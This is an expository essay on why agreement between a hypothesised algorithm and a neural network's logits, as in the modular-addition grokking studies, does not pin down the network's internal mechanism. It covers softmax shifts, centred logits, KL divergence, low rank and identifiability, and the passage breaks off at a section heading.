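# Why matching a neural network's logits does not identify its mechanism

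## What does it mean for a hypothesised algorithm to match a network's logits?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the algorithm that a trained neural network carries out. Its clearest successes involve small networks that learn arithmetic or algebra, because a researcher can write down a candidate algorithm for these tasks in full. The researcher can then calculate the score that the algorithm would give to every possible answer and compare those scores with the network's own, which are called its logits. Sometimes the two sets of scores agree very closely. This agreement supports the conclusion that the network runs the algorithm only to the extent that it rules out other mechanisms inside the network.

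### Logits, softmax and the unembedding matrix

A network that chooses among a fixed set of answers processes its input in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last hidden layer produces a vector called the last hidden state. Another matrix, the unembedding matrix, converts this vector into logits. It has one row per candidate answer, and the dot product of that row and the last hidden state is the answer's logit.

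Logits can be any real numbers. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Addition modulo p

The standard test case is addition modulo p. The inputs are two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and the correct output is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, on a clock p = 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

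In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models, on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. It began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

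The algorithm they proposed treats addition as rotation. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let wₖ = 2πk/p. The network's first step turns a and b into points on a circle at the angles wₖa and wₖb, which it stores as sines and cosines. Its middle layers then add the angles by means of the school identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally the output weights rotate the result back by wₖc for each candidate answer c, which gives cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). That cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network repeats this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results, so that the five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still gives this as the accepted account.

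### Comparing two tables of scores

The test itself is simple. From the algorithm, a researcher computes the synthetic logit of each answer c for each input pair:

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

With p = 113, this fills a table of 113 × 113 × 113 entries, about 1.44 million. Running the network on every pair fills a second table of the same size with its logits. The only free quantities are the weights αₖ, one per frequency. Nanda and colleagues chose them by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The fit explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, meaning that the remaining squared differences came to 5% of the logits' total squared variation.

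Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, also measured the agreement as a correlation. They centred the logits by subtracting, for each input, the mean over the candidate answers, then laid each table out as one long vector and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the researcher can rescale the synthetic table freely, the variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained. In eight networks for addition modulo 113, the predicted cosines explained between 92.7% and 98.1% of the logit variance, but in networks that multiply permutations the corresponding prediction sometimes explained less than 40%.

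Five fitted numbers reproduce most of a table with over a million entries, so the 95% match is not luck. But Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by inspecting the network, and they fitted the weights to the logits they wanted to explain. The algorithm therefore predicted only the form of the table, and the frequencies and weights came from the network. Replacing the real logits with the fitted ones removed the unexplained 5% and improved the network's performance. The test loss, a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

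### Four grades of agreement

A hypothesised algorithm can match a network's logits in several senses, some much easier to achieve than others. Suppose that on one input a network gives three candidate answers the logits 12, 0 and −3. The table compares these logits with four made-up predictions, ordered from the weakest agreement to the strongest.

| Agreement with the network | Logits | Probabilities | Centred logits |
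|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 12, 0, −3 | 0.999994, 0.000006, 0.0000003 | 9, −3, −6 |
| Same top answer | 2, 0, 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Same probabilities, to within 0.00001 | 15, 0, −15 | 0.9999997, 0.0000003, about 10⁻¹³ | 15, 0, −15 |
| Same logits up to a shift | 9, −3, −6 | identical to the network's | 9, −3, −6 |
| Same raw logits | 12, 0, −3 | identical to the network's | 9, −3, −6 |

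A full match at any grade requires the agreement to hold on every input, not just one.

Giving the same top answer as a network is very weak evidence that an algorithm is the network's mechanism. As the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out, two very accurate models cannot disagree much. If each is right 99% of the time, they differ on at most 2% of inputs. If a network always adds correctly, every correct method of addition will match its top answers, including counting on fingers.

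The second and third grades are equivalent when the match is exact. Softmax makes the difference between two logits equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so if the probabilities are identical, the two sets of logits can differ only by a constant. The grades differ when the match is approximate. In the table, the prediction 15, 0, −15 reproduces the network's probabilities almost perfectly, yet one of its centred logits is off by 9. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trace the problem to answers with almost no probability, where large changes in the logits barely affect the usual measures of distance between distributions. They recommend measuring the distance between centred logits instead.

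Variance explained, computed on centred logits, is an approximate version of the third grade. Correlation alone is slightly looser, because doubling every synthetic logit leaves the correlation unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme.

### What counts as a different mechanism

If a researcher reorders the neurons in a hidden layer and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network's output stays the same on every input. The output also stays the same if the researcher doubles the weights coming into a ReLU neuron and halves the weights going out. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue changes of this kind in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. These changes affect only how the weights represent the computation, so it would be unreasonable to call the result a new mechanism.

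So we have to define a difference in mechanism causally. Two networks have different mechanisms if, no matter how we reorder and rescale their neurons to line them up, some internal intervention applied to both still produces different outputs.

Two tiny networks that receive x₁ and x₂ can both output x₁ on every input but compute it differently. The first holds x₁ in one neuron and x₂ in another, and outputs only the value of the first neuron. The second holds x₁ + x₂ in one neuron and x₂ in the other, and outputs their difference. If the second neuron in each is set to zero, the first network still outputs x₁, while the second outputs x₁ + x₂. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show that in two-layer linear networks, nearly any pattern of hidden activity is compatible with the same outputs unless some further constraint applies, such as keeping the weights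 as small as possible. They chose weights for which the hidden states trace the shape of an elephant. Some of their solutions, like the second network above, bring irrelevant input into the hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer.

Someone could argue that x₁ + x₂ and x₂ are just another coordinate system for x₁ and x₂, and that a fair comparison would translate the intervention too, which would make the difference disappear. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, therefore requires the researcher to specify which internal changes are allowed before comparing anything. That seems right, and it means that whether two mechanisms differ always depends on which interventions are allowed.

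Lžičař's main example is a lookup table set against a shared rule, and addition modulo 3 is enough to show it. There are nine input pairs. The lookup table stores three logits for each pair, 27 numbers in all. The shared rule stores only 12, 0 and −3, and gives answer c the first, second or third of these according to whether c − a − b leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. For the input (0, 1), the rule gives the answers 0, 1 and 2 the logits −3, 12 and 0. Copy all the rule's results into the lookup table and the two agree in every entry, at the strongest grade. Then change a stored 12 to −12. The lookup table holds nine separate 12s, so the change spoils one sum. The rule holds a single 12, and the change spoils all nine. (For general p, Lžičař counts p²(p − 1) independent ways to change the lookup table's predictions, against p − 1 for the rule.)

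Researchers cannot directly read which numbers a trained network stores where, so they rely on two standard interventions. One is ablation, which removes a component or direction, or replaces its value, and measures the effect on the output. If the computation depends on that component, performance should fall.

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another, and compares the resulting output with the algorithm's prediction. If a network computes the remainder of a + b before scoring the answers, copying the remainder from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer from 1 to 2.

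Sun and Toneva (2026) use a coarser definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where two high-level algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They hand-built six transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All had at least 96% accuracy, but their hidden states differed. On a scale where 1 means that two algorithms are indistinguishable from their hidden states, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. One argument for a coarser definition is that a different circuit need not be a different algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

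### What a match rules out, and what it leaves open

A good match rules out many algorithms. Over the whole logit table, cosines at different frequencies have zero correlation, so an algorithm that scored answers with frequency 20 alone could not match a network whose logits combine frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Trained networks do differ in this way. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three transformers on addition modulo 53 from different random starting weights, and each learned its own set of rotations. Such differences should show up in the logits.

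An exact match can also constrain a network's last hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues start from a known theorem about two networks that give identical probabilities on every input. If their last hidden states have the same number of dimensions, and the states and unembeddings of one network span all of those dimensions, then the two networks' last hidden states are equal up to an invertible linear map. The theorem does not cover the modulo-113 network as it stands, because its last hidden state has 128 dimensions and the differences among 113 unembedding rows can span at most 112. Even where the theorem applies, it does not restrict the depth or design of the earlier layers.

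Most of the mechanism is in those earlier layers. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, six frequencies stand out in the first step, but only five matter significantly later, and nobody could infer the sixth from the logits. The logits also cannot rule out a lookup table with the same entries. The network correctly answers pairs outside its training set, which is separate evidence against a table of memorised training examples.

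Besides the logits, Nanda and colleagues examined the modular addition network's weights and individual neurons, and ran ablations. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, regard similar input–output behaviour as the bare minimum for an interpretation. They also want each step of the algorithm to match the corresponding part of the network, and the network's output to stay about the same when the step replaces that part. On their reading, Nanda and colleagues provided this kind of evidence for individual steps but did not check whether small errors compound from one step to the next.

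Trained networks with the same behaviour can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Interchange interventions showed that the smallest group of hidden units carrying the odd-or-even value had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. He, Wu and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs, read after a fixed delay, have exactly the same probabilities for every input, so no number of trials that only set the input and read that output can tell them apart. But recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

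## Which differences between logits are invisible in the predictions?

Some of the numbers in a logit table have no effect on the network's predictions. If we add the same constant c to all the logits of one input, softmax returns the same probabilities as before, because exp(c) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

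The logits 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to each logit gives 7, 6 and 5, whose exponentials are about 1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4. Dividing each exponential by their total, about 1,648.5, gives the same probabilities.

*The Z-loss* (2016) notes that softmax is invariant to shifting the logits but not to scaling them. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and halving them gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The top answer stays the same, but the confidence changes. Doubling a whole table of logits doesn't change its correlation with another table. Shifting one input's logits does change the correlation between raw tables, although the predictions stay the same.

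### One free constant per input

Softmax treats each input separately, so the constant added to the logits can differ from input to input. With k candidate answers, each input therefore has one arbitrary number and k − 1 meaningful contrasts, such as the gaps between the first answer's logit and each of the others. For addition modulo 113, the table of logits has 1,442,897 entries, which give 12,769 shifts (one per input pair) and 1,430,128 contrasts. This is why Lžičař counts p²(p − 1) independent changes for a lookup table with p³ entries.

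Lžičař treats two sets of logits as the same point whenever they differ by a shift, which gives the space of logits modulo shifts. Each point in this space contains exactly one set of logits that sums to zero, called the centred logits.

Centred logits hold the same information as the probabilities. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a formula for recovering them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of the logarithms. For probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the logarithms are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting their mean leaves 1, 0 and −1, the centred version of the logits 2, 1 and 0. This is useful because companies that sell access to language models typically release log-probabilities but not logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the same step to get centred logits from such models.

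### Where shifts come from

Subtracting the same vector from every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount, so no prediction changes. The amount is the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state, so it varies between inputs. If the vector is the average row, this subtracts the mean logit from each of the input's logits. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested this with 100 random changes to an unembedding matrix, which also included invertible linear changes to the hidden state. Over 1,000 hidden states, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

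Training does little to keep shifts small. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits sums to zero over the answers, so plain gradient descent would not change the average unembedding row. But most networks are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, so the steps no longer cancel. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained language models with 16 to 221 million parameters and found that the mean logit drifted far from zero at high learning rates. Subtracting the average row from every row after each training step kept the mean logit at zero without changing the probabilities, the loss or its gradients.

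Adding the same number to every logit can change the predictions in two practical cases. The first is rounding. Computers store large numbers less precisely, so a large shift can erase a small difference between logits. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first answer should have probability 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if 128.5 is rounded to 128. The second is soft-capping, which some models apply just before softmax to keep logits within a fixed range, for instance by replacing z with 30 tanh(z/30). This cap turns logits of 0 and 10 into values 9.6 apart, but logits of 30 and 40 into values only 3.3 apart. In such a model, a shift is sure to leave the predictions unchanged only if it is applied after the cap.

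### How predictions respond to small changes

Shifts are the extreme case of something more general: equal-sized changes to the logits can have very unequal effects on the predictions. Suppose an input has probabilities q and each logit changes by a small amount eᵢ. The probability of answer i then changes by about qᵢ(eᵢ − ē), where ē is the average of the changes weighted by q. For all answers together, this is the matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ multiplied by the vector e. The first term has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second has qᵢqⱼ in row i, column j. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) derives it as the derivative of softmax. For q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it is:

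| Change in the probability of | per unit rise in logit 1 | per unit rise in logit 2 | per unit rise in logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Answer 2 | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Answer 3 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the first logit by 0.1 changes them by about 0.025, −0.015 and −0.010. The softmax Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits. Each of its rows sums to zero, so raising all three logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. As long as every answer has some probability, these equal shifts are the only logit changes that the matrix sends to zero.

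The same matrix appears in an approximation to the KL divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/rᵢ), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities r lies from another set q. For small logit changes e, the divergence is about ½eᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)e. This is half the variance of the changes, with each answer weighted by its probability under q, so changes to the logits of very improbable answers barely affect it.

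Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) show in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that logit error can grow while prediction error shrinks. They rounded the unembedding matrix of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft language model, to four-bit numbers. Before rounding, they subtracted a multiple of the average row from every row, which doesn't change the predictions by itself but does change the rounding errors. With a multiple of 4, the KL divergence from the original model fell from 1.22 to 0.35, although the squared logit error roughly tripled. A shift common to all answers explains little of that increase, since the error still grew 2.8-fold after they removed the shift.

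With a second rounding method, the squared error more than doubled on answers whose original probability was below one in a million, but fell from 35.0 to 13.5 on answers whose original probability was at least 1%. The answers at or above 1% accounted for 72% of the improvement, measured by the variance formula above.

### What shifts do to the synthetic-logit test

The cosines in the modular addition algorithm sum to zero over the candidate answers, so the synthetic logits are already centred. A shift in the network's logits is therefore uncorrelated with them, and it adds variance that the fit cannot explain with any choice of weights.

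For addition modulo 3 with a single frequency of weight 2, the synthetic logits are 2 for the right answer and −1 for the other two. Suppose the network computes these logits and then adds 10 to each when a = 0, 13 when a = 1 and 7 when a = 2. The table shows the three inputs with b = 0; the other six repeat the pattern.

| Input | Synthetic logits | Network's logits | Minus the global mean of 10 | Centred for each input |
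|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 12, 9, 9 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| 1 + 0 | −1, 2, −1 | 12, 15, 12 | 2, 5, 2 | −1, 2, −1 |
| 2 + 0 | −1, −1, 2 | 6, 6, 9 | −4, −4, −1 | −1, −1, 2 |

The network's logits and the synthetic logits both give the right answer a probability of 0.91 on every input, so the algorithm predicts the network perfectly. But in the raw table, the synthetic logits account for only 18 of the 972 in summed squared logits, or 1.9%. Subtracting one global mean reduces the total to 72 and raises the share to 25%, a correlation of 0.5. Only subtracting each input's own mean gives the correct figure of 100%.

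In general, if the shifts have s times the variance of the centred logits, leaving the shifts in divides the variance explained by 1 + s and the correlation by the square root of 1 + s. In the example, s is 3. Chughtai and colleagues reported that their algorithm explained 84.8% of the variance in the centred logits of a network that multiplies permutations of five objects. If they had left in shifts with half the variance of the centred logits, the algorithm would have explained 56.5%.

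Shifts can also inflate the score if the hypothesis is allowed to fit them. In the example, a hypothesis that predicts a logit of 10 for all three answers when a = 0, 13 when a = 1 and 7 when a = 2 accounts for 98% of the raw squared logits. Yet it assigns every answer a probability of one third, so it contains no information about addition.

This second error cannot affect the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition, because sums of cosines over the answers cannot fit a shift. Any shifts left in their table could only have lowered the figure. The unexplained 5% cannot consist entirely of shifts, because removing it changed the test loss, which removing shifts never does.

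The same problem arises when researchers measure how much one part of a network contributes. Suppose a layer writes along a hidden direction that has the same dot product with every unembedding row, and so adds 5 to all 113 logits. The layer seems to raise the right answer's logit by 5, and it moves the vector of logits by about 53, but ablating it would not change any prediction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and centred the logits before every comparison, which would reduce this layer's contribution to zero.

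### Which comparisons are safe

Centred logits, differences between logits and KL divergence are all unaffected by shifts, but they differ in what else they leave out.

Comparing centred logits discards only the shifts. It is the natural choice for a hypothesis about the whole logit table, provided that we also centre any synthetic logits that do not already sum to zero. However, it counts every answer equally, even the most improbable. In a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words, most of the distance may come from words that the model would almost never produce.

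A single logit difference, such as the one between the right answer and its closest rival, is easy to interpret but omits the other k − 2 contrasts, which using all the pairs restores. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two sets of centred logits equals the sum, over all pairs of answers, of the squared gap between the two sets' logit differences, divided by k. For example, the logits 12, 0 and −3 from the earlier comparison and the prediction 15, 0 and −15 have pairwise differences that are 3, 12 and 15 apart. The squares of these gaps add up to 378, and dividing by 3 gives 126, which is also the squared distance between the centred logits.

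The KL divergence for the same pair is only about 0.000017. Nielsen and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most half the squared logit distance, so close logits guarantee close predictions. Their bound in the other direction is very weak. It allows the squared logit distance to be about 760 million times the KL divergence, even when every probability in both models is at least one in a million.

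KL divergence is the right measure for checking whether an algorithm reproduces a network's predictions, but it is a poor test of the form of the logits when the network is very confident. The modular addition network assigns nearly all of the probability to the right answer, so almost any correct method with similar confidence would have a KL divergence from it close to zero, whether or not it used cosines. Variance explained on centred logits is a much stricter test here.

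None of these measures can distinguish between two hypotheses whose logits differ only by a constant. Two of the algorithms proposed for the permutation networks differ in this way.

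## Why do a few directions explain most of the logits, and what does that prove?

The centred logits of the modular addition network can vary in 112 dimensions, yet ten of them hold at least 95% of the variance. A school identity explains the number ten. For a single frequency w,

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

At each frequency w, the candidate answer c appears only in cos(wc) and sin(wc). Evaluating each function at c = 0 to 112 gives an answer direction, a vector with one entry per candidate answer. The synthetic logits for every input pair are a weighted sum of these directions, two for each of the five frequencies, or ten in total. Ten random directions would capture about 9% of the variance on average, so the concentration of variance in so few directions is not due to chance, but it is weaker evidence for the rotation algorithm than it seems.

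### Width puts a ceiling on rank

The rank of a table is the smallest number of directions from which we can build all its rows. Suppose the last hidden state h has d entries and there are k candidate answers, so that the unembedding matrix W has k rows and d columns. The logits are then

Wh = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + h_d u_d

where u₁ to u_d are the columns of W. Each column is an answer direction, and the earlier layers affect only the d coefficients. The logit table therefore has rank at most d, however many inputs and answers there are.

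Suppose d = 2 and five answers have the unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). The hidden state (3, 1) then gives the logits 3, 1, 4, 2 and 7. The third logit equals the sum of the first two on every input, whatever algorithm produced the hidden state.

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) applied this limit to language models, which at the time had hidden states with a few hundred entries and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words. They compared a model's logits with the table of true log-probabilities. Adding a different constant to each row of a table changes its rank by at most 1, so such shifts do little to overcome the limit. If the hidden state size d is smaller than the rank of the true table minus 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. They suspected that the true table for natural language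 has a very high rank, though they could not prove it, and they proposed averaging several softmax distributions to avoid the limit. The standard softmax is still the most popular choice for transformers, according to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

The ceiling is also less restrictive than it sounds. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely word its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. If the k unembedding rows are spaced evenly around a circle, a hidden state that points at one of them gives that word the highest logit, and lengthening the hidden state raises the word's probability smoothly from 1/k towards 1. A table of rank 2 can therefore identify the most likely word correctly on every input. Godey and Artzi see a larger problem in training,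 where the output layer removes 95–99% of the size of the gradient before it reaches the earlier layers.

In the modular addition network, ten directions explain most of the logits because of what the network learned. Its last hidden state has 128 entries, more than the 112 dimensions available to the logits, so its width does not force the low rank.

### Low rank over whole continuations

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a finding with a similar name about a different matrix. The paper splits a text into a history and a future. Its matrix has one row for each history and one column for each combination of a future and a possible next word. Each entry is the centred logit of that word after the history followed by the future, so a single row holds the model's predictions for every way the text might continue.

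Width does not usefully limit the rank of this matrix. Suppose d = 1, so all logit vectors are multiples of one fixed vector v. Take histories A and B and futures C and D, and let the multiple be 1 for the texts AC and BD and 0 for AD and BC. In the ordinary table, each of the four texts has a row that is a multiple of v, so the rank is 1. In the new matrix, row A is v followed by zeros and row B is zeros followed by v, so the rank is 2. With more histories and futures, the rank can be as large as the number of histories.

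Golowich and colleagues measured the matrix's rank in five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of which, Mamba, is not a transformer. They sampled about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. The full matrix would have around 10¹³ entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 words most likely to follow it. They then computed the singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that add up to the matrix. The best rank-r approximation keeps only the r largest pieces.

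The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α). For most of the matrices, α was slightly above 1/2. It was 0.536 for the language model OLMo-7b and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training.

The value 1/2 matters because the squared error of a rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, which is proportional to the sum of i^(−2α) over all i greater than r. If α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite as the matrix grows, so for any tolerated relative error some fixed rank is enough. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and a small relative error requires a rank proportional to the size of the matrix. That rank would grow exponentially with the length of the histories, because the number of possible histories does.

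An exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold of 1/2. The relative error shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving it would take about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, so it could drop below 1/2 for larger matrices. Their text-generation experiment is more persuasive. They fitted a prompt's row as a weighted combination of the rows for nonsense prompts made of shuffled words, then continued the original prompt by querying the model only on the nonsense prompts. Over 15 steps, their predictions were closer to the model's own than those of every baseline, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

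They also prove that a simple latent-variable model with a state x of d numbers can reproduce a language model's distribution exactly if and only if the history-by-future matrix has rank at most d wherever one cuts the text. At each step, the latent-variable model draws the next word from softmax(Bx), where B is a matrix that can depend on the position, and then multiplies x by another matrix that depends on the word and the position.

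A transformer could match the latent-variable model's logits without sharing its mechanism. If the transformer's matrix had rank exactly d, the two models would have the same centred logits on every text. The transformer would still compute them through attention over the earlier words, and would not need a d-number state that a matrix updates at each step.

A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, gives an algorithm that queries a model's logits and builds a close copy of its distribution in polynomial time, if the model is close enough to low rank. The proof requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank d, but in OLMo2-1b it fell only as about d^(−0.1).

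### The same subspace, reached in different ways

Any mechanism that writes to the same answer directions produces logits with the same low rank. For addition with one frequency, the coefficients on the two directions are cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). A network could compute them by multiplying sines and cosines of a and b, or look them up in a stored table, and the logits would be the same. Two algorithms that researchers have proposed for trained modular addition networks also share an output subspace.

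Explaining 95% of the variance with ten directions is also a much looser test than explaining it with the synthetic logits. With ten directions, there are ten free numbers to fit for each input pair, 127,690 in all, while the synthetic table has five. The synthetic table also predicts how the coefficients depend on a + b. But it gives only their values, so a good fit doesn't show how the network computes them.

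Even the coefficients depend on a choice of coordinates. Let A be any invertible d × d matrix. Replacing W by WA and h by A⁻¹h changes no logit, because

(WA)(A⁻¹h) = Wh

Take the first three answers from the earlier example, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the hidden state (3, 1). If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new unembedding rows are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and the new hidden state is (2, 1). Both versions give the logits 3, 1 and 4. But if we ablate the first entry of each hidden state by setting it to zero, the first version gives 0, 1 and 1, and the second gives 1, 1 and 2. Matching the logits therefore does not support a claim about what a particular neuron in the last hidden state represents.

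Many transformers rescale the last hidden state to a fixed length. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that this narrows the choice of A to rotations and reflections, which still mix the neurons.

### What equal predictions do fix

Apart from the choice of coordinates, equal predictions can determine the last hidden state completely. This is the theorem mentioned earlier, and the proof by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, is short. Let two models have hidden states h(x) and h′(x) of the same width d, and unembedding rows wᵢ and w′ᵢ. If their probabilities are equal, so are their logit differences:

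(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h(x) = (w′ᵢ − w′ⱼ) · h′(x)

Each equation amounts to one linear measurement of the hidden state. Choose d pairs of answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and stack those vectors as the rows of two square matrices, D and D′. Then Dh(x) = D′h′(x), and since D is invertible,

h(x) = D⁻¹D′h′(x)

The matrix D⁻¹D′ is the same for every input, so the two hidden states are equal up to one invertible linear map.

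The diversity condition requires d independent differences, and therefore at least d + 1 answers. Large language models meet it easily because they have tens of thousands of possible next words and hidden states only a few thousand wide. The modulo-113 network has too few answers to meet it, so at least 16 dimensions of its last hidden state have no effect on any prediction.

Those spare dimensions could hold any information. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes a general argument from the same gap. If we append any extra information q(x) to a hidden state and give it zero weight in the output layer, no prediction changes. But a researcher who examines the hidden state can read q(x) from it, and might wrongly conclude that the network uses q(x).

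Even when the condition holds, the theorem does not constrain the earlier layers, so it cannot distinguish between very different networks that meet the condition. For example, a trigonometric network and a lookup table both satisfy it perfectly if they end in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

### When the match is only approximate

Two separately trained networks almost never agree exactly, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when they agree only approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their hidden states. Their construction rearranges the answers' unembedding vectors, moves each group of hidden states along with its answer, and makes all the unembedding vectors very long.

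For example, one network adds modulo 5 using frequency 1, and another does so using frequency 2, each with a weight of 30. The table shows their logits by how far a candidate answer is above the correct one, modulo 5.

| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 30 | 9.3 | −24.3 | −24.3 | 9.3 |
| Frequency 2 | 30 | −24.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | −24.3 |

Both networks give the right answer a probability within about two billionths of 1, and the KL divergence between their output distributions is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. But the correlation between their logit tables is exactly zero. The networks arrange the answers around the circle in different orders, and the best linear map from one network's hidden states to the other's predicts nothing. The 2025 paper also reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, can classify about equally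 well but have clearly dissimilar last hidden states.

The later paper by Nielsen and colleagues on the distance between centred logits supplies a guarantee that KL divergence does not. It measures the similarity of two models' hidden states by their mean canonical correlation, an average of correlations after the best linear alignment, which equals 1 when a linear map relates them exactly. For two models of width d,

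mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − Δ² / (dμ)

Here Δ² is the average squared distance between the two models' centred logits, and μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the d directions they occupy.

Suppose the second model's logits reproduce 95% of the variance in the first's. If the first model's logits vary equally in all d directions, then dμ is the total variance and the correlation must be at least 0.95. If the weakest direction has only a tenth of the average variance, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.5, and at a twentieth the guarantee disappears. A high percentage of variance explained therefore constrains the strong directions of the hidden state much better than the weak ones. In the modulo-5 example, Δ² is 4,500 and dμ is 2,250, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

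Nielsen and colleagues also tested the practical difference by training student networks to copy a teacher. On one dataset of synthetic bird images, a linear classifier could read an attribute such as crest colour from the teacher's last hidden state with 92% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was 72–75% accurate for students that matched the logits, but only 6% accurate for students that minimised the KL divergence (guessing would give 3%). Yet the students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher, at 93% against 91%. These were small experiments with image classifiers, and it is an open question whether the same holds for large language models.

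### The earlier layers

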